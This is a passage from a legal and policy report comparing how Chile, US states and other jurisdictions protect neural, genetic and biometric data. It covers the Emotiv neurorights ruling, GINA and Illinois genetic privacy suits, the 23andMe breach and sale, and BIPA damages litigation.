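Emotiv answered that Girardi had expressly consented and could have withdrawn his consent at any time but never asked to. It said the risks he listed were hypothetical and would apply to any online service. It also argued that the research data was anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's 1999 data protection law did not cover.

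The Santiago Court of Appeals asked the government for advice. The Public Health Institute and the health ministry replied that Insight needed no authorisation for sale. The customs service said importing it required a certificate, and found none on file. In May 2023 the court dismissed the claim because the risks were abstract and Girardi had agreed to the terms.

The Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), the country's Supreme Court, reversed that decision on 9 August. It quoted the 2021 paragraph, called it a direct mandate of protection, and cited international declarations on science and human rights. It then turned to a 2006 law requiring participants in scientific research to give prior, express and informed consent. The court held that Emotiv could not treat a customer's acceptance of its terms as consent to research, and that anonymizing the data did not remove the need to ask. It also said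 that the responsible authority should examine this kind of technology before anyone sells it in Chile.

The judges found violations of two of the four rights, integrity and privacy. They found no violation of freedom of conscience, the closest of the four to the freedom of thought that critics of neurorights often invoke.

Girardi did not get everything he had asked for. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings and told the health institute and customs to assess the device under the rules it had described, but it did not order a new privacy policy or ban sales. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* notes that the headsets remain on sale in other countries, which implies that Emotiv left the Chilean market, although the judgment required only a review.

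### What the amendment added

International coverage presented the judgment as a victory for neurorights. Most of its grounds, however, existed before October 2021.

| What the court decided | Legal source | Did it need the 2021 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on user data requires specific consent | 2006 law on research on human beings | No |
| Emotiv violated privacy | Article 19, number 4 | No |
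| Emotiv violated physical and mental integrity | Article 19, number 1 | No, but the 2021 paragraph belongs to the same number |
| The device lacked an import certificate | Customs rules based on a 1982 law | No |
| Emotiv must delete Girardi's recordings | No separate ground given; the 1999 data protection law already provided for deletion | No |
| The health authority must examine the device | General reasoning that followed the 2021 paragraph | Probably |

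The amendment mattered most in the last row. Two health bodies had told the courts that Insight needed no authorisation, so the Supreme Court needed a reason to demand an assessment anyway. The judges could have relied on the older guarantee of integrity, but the 2021 paragraph let them say that the constitution itself required special care with brain data.

This is also the part of the judgment that lawyers have criticised most. Bravo (2024) argues that the court changed the rules for the whole product without explaining what the health agencies had got wrong. Insight had been a personal gadget, like a smartwatch that records a pulse, but the court treated it as a tool for biomedical research. In his view, a court that finds an agency's assessment clearly mistaken should annul it, give reasons and order a new one. Belisario and colleagues add that it is unclear how a company is supposed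 to follow the 2006 law in an app, since the law requires a consent document signed by the participant, the head of the research and the director of the centre where it takes place.

The critics would have decided the case on data protection alone. If an EEG recording is personal data, the 1999 law entitled Girardi to have it deleted. The court could have ruled on that basis and said whether the recording was also sensitive data, which would have helped every later user, but it did neither. However, the 1999 law offered no obvious answer to Emotiv's claim that anonymous research data fell outside it, so the court would still have needed the 2006 law, or something like it, to settle that claim.

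The 2021 amendment seems to have mattered less than the judges did. It was already in force when the Court of Appeals dismissed the claim, and eleven weeks later the Supreme Court upheld the claim on the same facts. The new text therefore did not guarantee a result, and judges who disliked Emotiv's terms might have ruled against the company under the older law alone. The amendment may have mattered more in getting the case started. Girardi had written it, and he and his lawyers later published an article in *Nature Biotechnology* about their win. Belisario and colleagues think the lawsuit was staged to lend legitimacy to the stalled bill.

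Less than seventeen months passed between the delivery of the headset and the final judgment, which was quick compared with the decades that some earlier corrections took. Girardi received no money because he had not asked for any. In Chile a judgment formally binds only the parties to the case, so another court could read the paragraph differently. Girardi was also an expert who had set out to test the law, so his single lawsuit is weak evidence of whether an ordinary customer would notice a problem or find a lawyer.

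### Four American definitions

American states took a more modest route and added neural data to existing privacy statutes. Colorado was first, in April 2024, followed by California that September and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) reports that Vermont was the fifth state to do so and that a Delaware bill had passed but still lacked the governor's signature.

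The duties and the enforcers were already in place, so the main difficulty was defining neural data. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* examines how lawmakers can draw a boundary around a category that could, in theory, include anything that reveals mental activity. The first four states each defined the term differently.

| State and start date | What counts | Main limit |
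|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Protects the data only if someone uses it, or means to use it, to identify a person |
| California, January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana, October 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, which the law calls neurotechnology data | Leaves out physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation or movement |
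| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Leaves out the peripheral nerves |

Suppose a customer wears a headset like Insight for half an hour while working. The app stores the raw EEG, calculates a stress score from it, logs head movements with a motion sensor, and times how fast the customer responds to on-screen prompts.

In California, the raw EEG is neural data. The stress score very probably is too, because the company derived it from a neural measurement and the exclusion applies only to inferences from other sources. Head movements and response times are not neural data. The results are the same in Montana, and Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) confirms that Montana's definition leaves out information drawn from downstream physical indicators. Connecticut's law also covers the EEG, and probably the score, because an EEG measures the brain.

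As worded, Colorado's neural data law, the first in the country, may not cover the most ordinary use of a consumer headset. The legislature placed neural data within a wider category of "biological data", which includes only data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. A company that uses EEG to measure its customers' stress, and already knows who they are from their accounts, is not using the EEG to identify them. The customers might still have protection if the stress score reveals a health condition, which Colorado's privacy act already treated as sensitive.

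If the company replaced the headset with a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand, Connecticut's definition would no longer apply. The other three might, subject to Colorado's condition about identification. If the company instead estimated stress from heart rate or typing speed, none of the four definitions would apply, even if the estimate were just as accurate. The customer's interest in keeping their state of mind private is the same in all three cases. Because these laws depend on the sensor, they could become outdated, as Congress's law on digital tape did, if companies learn to infer mental states from signals that cost less to collect.

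States also differ in what they require once data meets the definition. Colorado and Connecticut require opt-in consent, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind* notes that Connecticut applies its rules even to companies too small for the rest of its privacy act. California mostly gives consumers a right to limit how a business uses the data. Montana's rules, which are in a genetic privacy act, require express consent for collection and set further consent rules for marketing, research and disclosure. The main dispute in Girardi's case was whether agreeing to a gadget's terms includes agreeing to research. Montana's legislature gave a clearer answer to that question in advance than Chile's constitution did.

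None of the four laws lets users sue a company solely for mishandling their neural data, so enforcement depends on state officials. By December 2026, Connecticut's rules had been in force for five months and Montana's for fourteen, which left little time for an investigation to end in a penalty. The laws also cover only the data. The medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste helped to found, told KFF Health News that the laws were meant to protect neural data, not to regulate the algorithms that use it.

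### Was the data already protected?

Lothar Determann, a privacy lawyer at Baker McKenzie, thinks the state laws were unnecessary. He argues that California's consumer privacy and medical confidentiality acts and the federal health privacy law HIPAA already covered neural data. Companies already had to tell people they were collecting data, honour opt-outs and let people see or delete their data. He thinks adding overlapping laws in response to headlines will confuse businesses, consumers and regulators.

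He is largely right about the basic rights in California. The state's act defines personal information broadly enough to include a recording linked to a customer's account, so a Californian in Girardi's position could have demanded its deletion even before the 2024 amendment. HIPAA is a weaker example because it applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, and Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) points out that companies collect most consumer neurotechnology data outside healthcare.

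The amendments mainly added a stricter level of protection. Privacy acts usually have a general tier for personal data and a higher one for sensitive data, and Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) found that neural data did not clearly belong in the higher tier under many state laws. Browning explains that the older labels fit badly because a brainwave recording is an electrical measurement, unlike a blood sample, and companies don't normally use it to identify people, as they would a fingerprint. Colorado still classified it as biological. Before the amendments, a regulator could have argued that an EEG is sensitive because it reveals a health condition, and might have won. The new definitions settle that argument for the devices they cover, in the states that have them.

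Residents of other states rely on general law such as Section 5, but many companies reserve broad rights in their terms, and it is hard to accuse a company of deception when its terms allow what it did. In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey announced the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and report on how to regulate it. Revision Legal reports that Congress had not enacted any neural data bill as of 2026.

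In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. According to Kiesow Cortez, the draft covered both devices that measure the nervous system and devices that change its activity, such as cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators. The American definitions cover only the first kind, because they regulate information. The recommendation does not bind governments. Members must put it before their national authorities and report on what they do about it, but each can decide whether to pass a new law, rely on an old one or do nothing.

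## Genetic information: the court record before and after special statutes

The neural data laws are too recent to have an enforcement record, but genetic information has a long one, from before and after Congress passed a special statute in 2008.

### A patient's right to know

John Moore went to the medical centre of the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1976 with a rare leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen and, before the operation, arranged to send parts of it to a research unit without telling Moore. Until 1983, Moore travelled from Seattle several times so that Golde could take blood, bone marrow and other samples, which Golde described as necessary for his health. Meanwhile, Golde used Moore's white blood cells to create a cell line, a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. The university patented it in 1984. A biotechnology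 company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and promised him and the university at least $330,000. These were Moore's allegations, which the courts assumed to be true to decide whether he had a claim.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), Moore relied on two old rules, the requirement that doctors obtain a patient's informed consent and the tort of conversion, which protects owners whose property someone else takes or uses. The Supreme Court of California accepted the consent claim and rejected the conversion claim. Earlier consent disputes had usually concerned medical risks, but the court readily extended the rule to require doctors to disclose a research or financial interest in an operation, because a patient would want to know about it.

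The property claim worried the court because conversion is a strict liability tort. Anyone who received the cells would be liable, even a scientist who knew nothing about how Golde had obtained them. Cell repositories were handling tens of thousands of requests for samples a year, and the court warned that a researcher would buy "a ticket in a litigation lottery" with each one. It thought the legislature should decide whether scientists must check the origin of their cells, after hearing from experts and the people affected.

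This left large gaps. The duty to disclose fell on the doctor, so the university, the other researcher and the companies could be liable only if the law held them responsible for Golde's conduct. A patient whose doctor decided to do research only after the operation had no claim, because the research plans could not have influenced the medical advice. The court also reasoned that the genetic material the defendants were using was the same in every human being. That is not true of a full genome, which can identify one person. Moore waited nearly fourteen years after his surgery for a ruling that only allowed his case to continue.

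### Secret tests at work

Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the federal government, required people to have a medical examination after it offered them a job. Seven clerical and administrative workers said they learned in about January 1995 that it had tested their blood and urine for syphilis, pregnancy or sickle cell trait (one copy of the gene that causes sickle cell anaemia) without asking them. The laboratory replied that it had put up signs listing the tests.

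In *Norman-Bloodsaw v. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed most of the claims to proceed. It held that secret testing for such intimate conditions could violate privacy rights under both the federal and California constitutions. The testing could also violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination by race or sex, because the laboratory had allegedly tested only black employees for sickle cell trait and only women for pregnancy.

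The workers lost under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), although it might have seemed the closest fit. The act restricts the medical examinations an employer can require before making a job offer and after the employee starts work. Between the offer and the first day of work, the employer can test for anything, as long as it keeps the results confidential and does not use them to discriminate against disabled people.

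The successful claims depended on facts that another case might lack. The federal constitution does not bind private companies, so most private employees could not have brought the constitutional claim. An employer that tested every recruit for sickle cell trait would have avoided the race claim. There is also little reason to credit the law with changing the laboratory's behaviour, since the laboratory had dropped compulsory testing for all three conditions before the workers sued. It said that the syphilis test was of limited use and that most black adults had already had the sickle cell test at birth.

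The ADA worked better against a railway, Burlington Northern Santa Fe. The company was requiring workers who reported carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful nerve condition in the wrist and hand, to give blood. It secretly tested the blood for a missing piece of chromosome 17 that may cause the condition in rare cases. A positive result could have helped the company argue that a worker's job had not caused the condition. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued on 9 February 2001, and within ten weeks the railway agreed to stop (EEOC 2001). The following year, it agreed to pay up to $2.2 million for claims by the workers it had sent for the examination, though it denied breaking the law. The EEOC (2002) counted 36 workers whom the railway had tested or tried to test, and did not find that it had used the tests to screen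 anyone out.

This case differed from the Berkeley case mostly in timing. The railway's workers had already started their jobs, and at that stage the ADA allows only work-related examinations. The EEOC also had a bolder theory, that an employer who acts on a gene is treating a healthy person as disabled. This theory would have covered recruits too, but it was much less certain because the Supreme Court had narrowed the act's definition of disability in 1999. The parties settled, so no judge ruled on the theory in this case.

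### What Congress added in 2008

Members of Congress first introduced a genetic discrimination bill in 1995, thirteen years before one became law. In the findings of the *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (GINA), Congress called existing federal protection incomplete and cited the Berkeley case as an example of genetic discrimination. The workers in that case had won most of their appeal under older law, so it was an odd example of a gap. In *Preempting Discrimination*, Jessica Roberts points out that Congress had no history of discrimination to correct. She identifies two aims of the law, preventing discrimination and promoting research, and thinks acting in advance may be both the law's best feature and its deepest flaw.

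Under Title I of the act, a health insurer cannot adjust a group's premiums because of genetic information, ask members to take a genetic test, or collect genetic information to decide whom to cover and at what price. An employer's health plan that violates these rules can face a penalty of $100 per person per day. Under Title II, employers with at least 15 staff cannot use genetic information in decisions about hiring, firing or promotion, and with a few exceptions they cannot ask for it or buy it. The ban on asking applies at every stage, including between the job offer and the first day, which closed the gap the Berkeley case had exposed.

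The definition of genetic information has three main parts:

- the person's own genetic tests
- the genetic tests of family members, out to fourth-degree relatives
- diseases that have appeared in family members.

The act defines a genetic test as any analysis of human DNA, or of related material such as RNA and proteins, that detects gene variants, mutations or chromosomal changes. The third part of the definition of genetic information, family medical history, turned out to be the most important in practice, because it covers the answer to an ordinary question like "Has anyone in your family had cancer?"

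Suppose a healthy woman's mother has Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and the daughter tests positive for the gene. Her health insurer cannot charge her more because of either fact, and an employer with 200 staff cannot dismiss her for either. Title II of GINA does not apply to an employer with only ten staff. Title I covers only health insurance, so life, disability and long-term care insurers can ask about her test, refuse her or charge her more unless state law prevents it. Florida, for example, extended protection to all three kinds of insurance in 2020. Once she develops symptoms, GINA no longer protects her from decisions based on the illness itself, and she has to rely on disability law and general health insurance law.

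Insurers have a real argument for the omission. Someone who knows she will probably die young could buy a great deal of life insurance at the normal price, and other customers would pay for it. Congress protected insurers' ability to price risk by leaving life insurance out, but this may have made some people reluctant to take a genetic test. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act, a later general statute, has also made part of Title I redundant by barring health insurers in the individual and small-group markets from charging people more because of their health, whatever the cause.

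### The warehouse case

In 2012, someone was repeatedly defecating in a Georgia warehouse where Atlas Logistics stored groceries. The company asked some employees for cheek swabs and had a laboratory compare their DNA with the evidence. Two employees, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, did not match. They complained to the EEOC, which turned them down, and then sued under GINA. Rubio (2017), in *The Secret Pooper Aftermath*, describes their suit as the first GINA case to go to trial.

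Nothing in the findings suggests that Congress expected anything like this. It was worried about employers who wanted to know which workers would fall ill, whereas Atlas wanted only to identify a culprit. But in *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), a federal judge held that the company had broken the law, because it had analysed human DNA and the act's definition of a genetic test does not require the test to reveal anything about health. The act's exception for forensic laboratories that test their own staff's DNA to detect contaminated samples supports this reading, since it would be unnecessary if tests for identity fell outside the act.

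The two men would probably have fared badly under older law, because they would have had to persuade a court that an identity test was a medical examination under the ADA, a question the railway settlement had left open.

The jury awarded them $2.23 million, Law360 reported. They could not keep all of it, because GINA uses Title VII's remedies, as the EEOC explained in its *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010). Title VII limits compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per person even for the largest employers, or $600,000 for the two of them. A broad definition had given them a claim that Congress never anticipated, but the 1991 cap still applied to it.

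### How often people use the act

Workers who want to sue under GINA must first file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC, usually within 180 days. The table combines the agency's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) with figures from EEOC (2025). The agency's fiscal year ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Charges including a GINA claim | All charges | GINA share |
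|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 201 | 99,922 | 0.20% |
| 2016 | 238 | 91,503 | 0.26% |
| 2017 | 206 | 84,254 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 76,418 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |
| 2023 | 361 | 81,055 | 0.45% |

In 2023, workers filed 29,160 charges of disability discrimination and 14,144 of age discrimination, about 81 and 39 times the number of GINA charges. GINA charges jumped in 2020, perhaps partly because employers began asking during the pandemic whether workers' relatives were ill.

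The amounts recovered were small as well. In 2020, charges that included a GINA claim brought in about $0.5 million of the $333.2 million that the EEOC recovered without going to court, or roughly $1,900 per GINA charge closed, compared with $4,700 per charge overall. The agency found no reasonable cause to continue in more than half of the GINA charges it closed that year. According to Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024*, the agency filed 111 lawsuits in fiscal 2024, and 1.8% of them included a GINA claim, which works out to two. An analysis on Mondaq found no EEOC lawsuits with a GINA claim in the first half of fiscal 2026.

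The low charge counts have at least three possible explanations, and the counts can't distinguish among them. Employers may rarely want genetic information, as Roberts's account of the act's origins suggests. The act may have deterred those who did. Or workers may not know about the law or notice when an employer breaks it, which surveys of public knowledge partly support. The Berkeley workers said they did not know about the tests for years, and people who fail to get a job seldom learn why.

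The cases the EEOC did bring mostly concerned questions on medical forms. In 2014, the nursing home Founders Pavilion paid $370,000 to settle the agency's first class case under the act, which also included claims under older statutes. The discount retailer Dollar General paid $1 million in 2023 after an Alabama warehouse made 498 applicants disclose illnesses in their families. The company stopped requiring medical examinations for those jobs after the agency sued, which is better evidence of changed conduct than the Berkeley case.

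### Illinois after twenty-five quiet years

Illinois passed its Genetic Information Privacy Act in 1998, ten years before Congress passed GINA. Both laws forbid employers to ask about family medical history, but the Illinois law gives people a much stronger private right of action. They can go straight to court and claim statutory damages of $2,500 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees.

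For years, hardly anyone sued under Illinois's genetic privacy law. Faegre Drinker's *Employers Beware Sudden Spike in Class Actions* (2023) counted two suits in 2021, none in 2022 and at least 20 in about eight months of 2023, most of them in August. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Privacy Suits Rise as Employers Probe Medical Histories* (2024) reported at least 30 proposed class actions filed in or moved to federal court by October 2024, against defendants including Ford, United Airlines and Union Pacific. Bloomberg Tax's *Avoid Illinois Genetic Privacy Lawsuits With Training, Consent* (2026) also lists insurers and genetic testing companies as common targets.

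The most likely cause is a change in how courts read "aggrieved," the word the act uses for people who can sue. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can be aggrieved under the state's biometric statute, which uses the same word, without suffering actual injury. A federal judge applied that reading to the genetic statute in July 2022, in *Bridges v. Blackstone*. Mondaq's *Employers Face New Area of Potential Liability in Genetic Information Privacy Claims* suggests that this decision may have prompted the later suits.

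The plaintiffs in *Bridges* lost. They argued that the investment firm Blackstone had unlawfully forced the disclosure of their genetic information by buying Ancestry, a family history company that tests customers' DNA. The appeals court held in May 2023 that an ordinary corporate takeover was not enough to show this. Lawyers for job applicants did not have this problem, because employers had asked their clients for the information directly.

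The Dollar General case shows roughly how much more is at stake under the Illinois act. Its 498 applicants shared a $1 million settlement with another group of workers, so each received at most about $2,000. Under the Illinois act, one violation per person would have cost the company about $1.2 million at the lower rate and $7.5 million at the higher one. Lawyers have a strong reason to look for such cases, and they do not need the EEOC to take an interest.

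The surge shows that people will enforce a law when suing pays, but it reveals less about how much harm the law prevents. Most of the suits concern a question that a doctor asked during an employment medical, and the plaintiffs do not have to prove that the employer used the answer. A special statute that nobody litigates can be as uncertain as the general law it was supposed to clarify, and the long period with few suits had left employers with almost no case law to guide them. Clark Hill's *Court Allows Two GIPA Cases to Proceed Based on Pre-Employment Physical Exams* (2024) describes two rulings that year, which let suits against Union Pacific and United Airlines continue, as among the first federal decisions to analyse the act's key employment provisions in any depth. Four months earlier, an Illinois state court had dismissed a similar suit against a hospital, finding that the hospital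 had asked only about the employee's own health, according to Inside Privacy's *Employers Beware New Wave of Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act Litigation*.

### The breach and sale of 23andMe

These employment cases have little to do with the companies that now hold the most genetic data on ordinary people. The largest test for their customers came from 23andMe, which analyses DNA from saliva that people send by post. In October 2023, it disclosed that intruders had entered about 14,000 accounts using passwords that customers had also used on other websites. From there, the intruders copied information about 6.9 million people through a feature that helps users find genetic relatives. In March 2025, the company filed for bankruptcy with the data of about 15 million customers as its main asset.

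GINA gave these customers no claim against 23andMe, because it regulates health insurers and employers. It would stop an employer from using the stolen information, but a life insurer could use it in most states. HIPAA did not apply because the company sold to consumers.

State genetic privacy statutes made some victims of the 23andMe breach eligible for extra compensation. The company agreed in 2024 to pay $30 million to settle the American lawsuits, an amount that later rose to as much as $50 million in its bankruptcy. The breach affected about 6.4 million Americans, so the original settlement came to less than $5 each. Residents of Alaska, California, Illinois and Oregon could claim an extra payment, estimated at $100, because their states' genetic privacy laws provide for statutory damages. Britain's data protection regulator fined 23andMe £2.31 million under general law for poor security.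 Canada's privacy commissioner, who investigated jointly with the British regulator, also found violations but had no power to impose a fine.

The sale of 23andMe was harder to challenge under consumer protection law. Its privacy policy had warned customers that it might transfer their data in a bankruptcy, so it was hard to argue that the company had deceived them. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to the officials overseeing the case that any buyer should honour the company's existing privacy promises, but the commission did not sue. Since 2005, bankruptcy law has provided for an independent ombudsman to advise the court when a bankrupt company's sale of personal information may conflict with its privacy policy, and the court appointed one. More than two dozen states also sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's express consent.

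A drug company, Regeneron, first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. Under the deal, 23andMe would move the data into a new subsidiary and sell that subsidiary. The judge approved it in June 2025 over the objections of California and a few other states, and did not accept that their genetic privacy laws prevented the sale. The outcome resembles *Bridges v. Blackstone*. Legislators wrote the consent rules for companies that hand data to outsiders, and these rules are hard to apply when an outsider buys the company.

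The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board. Pressure from the states and scrutiny in the bankruptcy court probably did more than any single statute to secure these promises. By June 2025, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data. California and several other states require testing companies to honour such requests, although 23andMe offered deletion to everyone. None of these laws had made the company secure its accounts well enough before the breach.

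### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada closed the life insurance gap with a criminal law. Its Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 forbids anyone to demand a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract or service. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of C$1 million. The federal government opposed the bill, Quebec challenged it, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2020 by five votes to four. Unlike GINA, the Act does not cover family history, so an insurer can still ask a Canadian applicant whether a parent had Huntington's disease. Its definition of a genetic test also refers to medical purposes such as predicting or diagnosing disease, so workers in the position of Lowe and Reynolds might have no claim under it.

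Britain has relied on an agreement between the government and the insurance industry since 2001. Under the current code, insurers do not require predictive genetic tests, and the only result they can ask for is for Huntington's disease, when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. The code can change without a vote in Parliament, but unlike Canada's law it has no criminal penalties, and it depends on insurers believing that the government would legislate if they broke it. Australian life insurers adopted a similar limit in 2019 and policed it themselves. Researchers at Monash University concluded that self-regulation was not protecting people adequately, and in September 2024 the Australian government announced that a statutory ban would replace it.

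## Biometric data: comparing jurisdictions that chose different laws

The main comparison is between Illinois, Texas and Washington, which all passed biometric data statutes but gave different people the power to enforce them. Elsewhere, regulators and judges applied consumer protection, human rights and general data protection law to the same technology.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
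| Passed | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Who can sue | Any person "aggrieved" by a violation | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Amount per violation | $1,000, or $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Up to $25,000 | Penalties under the state's general consumer protection act |
| First major case | Facebook, 2015 | Meta, 2022 | None known |

### The Illinois act and its fixed damages

Illinois legislators acted after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt. Customers feared that it would sell their prints to raise money. Years later, 23andMe's customers had the same worry about their data.

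Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private company must publish a policy on how long it keeps biometric data and when it will destroy it. Before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It cannot sell the data, and it needs consent to pass the data on, with a few exceptions. It must also store the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry (Justia, *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes*, 2022). The act exempts government agencies, their contractors and many banks.

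Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, a person who wins a biometric privacy lawsuit can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if it is larger, plus lawyers' fees.

For ten years it was unclear whether someone who had lost nothing could claim these sums. Six Flags, an amusement park company, took a 14-year-old boy's fingerprint for his season pass, and his mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued because the company had not obtained written consent. Six Flags replied that her son had suffered no harm and so was not "aggrieved". In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of the act's rules was enough. This is the ruling that a federal judge later extended to the genetic privacy act.

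Plaintiffs filed about two suits a year from 2008 to 2016, according to Maatman and Riley's *DMCAR Trend #4*. Harger's *Who Benefits from BIPA?* counts 9 suits in 2018 and 134 in 2019. Employers were adopting fingerprint time clocks throughout this period, but that could hardly explain such a jump in a single year. Filings kept growing and reached 427 in 2024.

The next dispute was about how to count violations. The hamburger chain White Castle made Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, scan her fingerprint to see her pay slips and use its computers. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because her claim arose with the first unlawful scan, about a decade earlier. Cothron answered that every scan created a new claim, and the Illinois Supreme Court agreed in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). The ruling let her suit proceed, but it also seemed to multiply the damages by the number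 of scans, since the act sets them "for each violation". White Castle warned that it could owe more than $17 billion to its 9,500 current and former workers.

Suppose a careless employer never gets a written release from a worker who scans a finger when she arrives and leaves, 250 days a year. Two weeks before *Cothron*, the same court had ruled that people have five years to sue, so she can claim for 2,500 scans.

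| | Counted per scan | Counted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | $2.5 million | $1,000 |
| Intentional or reckless violation | $12.5 million | $5,000 |

A negligent employer with 100 such workers would owe $250 million or $100,000, depending on how violations are counted. Both amounts would double if it also sent each scan to a payroll company without consent, because disclosure is a separate violation.

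These figures are maximums. The court noted in *Cothron* that judges seemed free to award less, and that nothing in the act suggested the legislature wanted to ruin businesses. This remark soon affected the only case to have reached a verdict by April 2024. In October 2022, a jury had found that the railway BNSF intentionally or recklessly violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers by scanning their fingerprints at its gates, and the drivers were awarded $228 million, or $5,000 each. After *Cothron*, the judge threw out the award, and BNSF then settled for $75 million, about $1,600 per driver before fees (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025, *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*).

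### The 2024 amendment and earlier scans

In August 2024, less than a year and a half after the court asked the legislature to reconsider the damages, Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. The amending act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release. This was quicker than most corrections of court-made rules, but the legislature did not specify whether the limit applied to lawsuits already under way.

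That omission led to twenty months of litigation. In November 2024, federal judge Elaine Bucklo ruled that the amendment applied to earlier suits. Nine days later, another judge in the same court ruled that it did not. Bucklo changed her mind in March 2025.

In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) that the state's amendment limiting damages applies to pending cases, settling the question for federal cases. Under Illinois law, changes to people's rights and duties normally apply only to later conduct, but procedural changes, including changes to remedies, also apply to pending cases. The plaintiffs argued that turning thousands of violations into one changed their rights. The court disagreed because the legislature had amended only the section on damages, and nobody had been guaranteed a particular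 sum, since judges could already award less. Reginald Clay, a truck driver who alleged about 1,500 scans, had stood to receive up to $7.5 million and could now receive $5,000.

State courts could still disagree, because the Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that Illinois appellate courts had not addressed the question. A federal court can generally hear an individual's claim under state law only if it is worth more than $75,000, and Clay's is now worth far less, so smaller claims may end up in state courts, which *Clay* does not bind.

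Large classes remain expensive even when judges calculate damages per person, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) points out. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that the Seventh Circuit turned down Apple's appeal against class certification, which lets one lawsuit cover everyone affected. The $32.5 billion in the headline corresponds to 6.5 million violations at $5,000 each. Union Pacific still faces a class action by potentially thousands of truck drivers after failing to stop it with the exemption for government contractors, according to Bilyk (2026) in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*.

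### Why settlements are a poor measure of harm

Almost every successful Illinois case ends in a settlement. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over a feature that suggested names for faces in photographs, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. TikTok paid $92 million, the dating apps Bumble and Badoo $40 million, and Kronos, which makes time clocks, $15.3 million. The ten largest Illinois biometric settlements totaled $206.85 million in 2024 and $136.6 million in 2025, according to Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend # 1* (2026).

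These sums are not a good measure of the injury that companies caused, because a defendant settles for what it expects to lose in court, and under *Rosenbach* a plaintiff does not have to prove any injury. Bloomberg Law's *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024) examines more than 100 settlements and reports that the average workplace settlement rose from $838 to $1,049 per person after *Cothron*. The mix of cases may have changed a little, but the 25% increase does not mean that fingerprint scans became more harmful after that decision in February 2023.

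Class size also affects how much each person receives. The median settlement was $900 per person in workplace cases, which typically covered under 800 people, and $207 in other cases, which typically covered about 63,000. The 724 or so members of a class that sued a crankshaft factory recovered $1,000 each, according to Bradley's *What to Expect When You’re Expecting a Biometric Class Action* (2022). That is more than twice what Facebook users received for having their faces mapped, though clocking in at the factory was probably not more than twice as harmful.

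Settlements also leave out many people. Lawyers have little reason to sue a company that cannot pay, and people who never learn that a camera scanned them do not complain. The act exempts government agencies, which use iris scans heavily. This probably explains why iris scans accounted for 13% of biometrics used for authentication between 2004 and 2016 but only 1% of the 909 federal suits that Fensom and colleagues studied. Published lists of settlements favour the largest and omit cases that judges dismissed.

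The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker* finds that nearly all of the suits are class actions alleging that a company collected data without the required notice or release. Settlement totals are therefore reasonable evidence of how much the act costs companies that ignore it, but weak evidence of how much people suffered.
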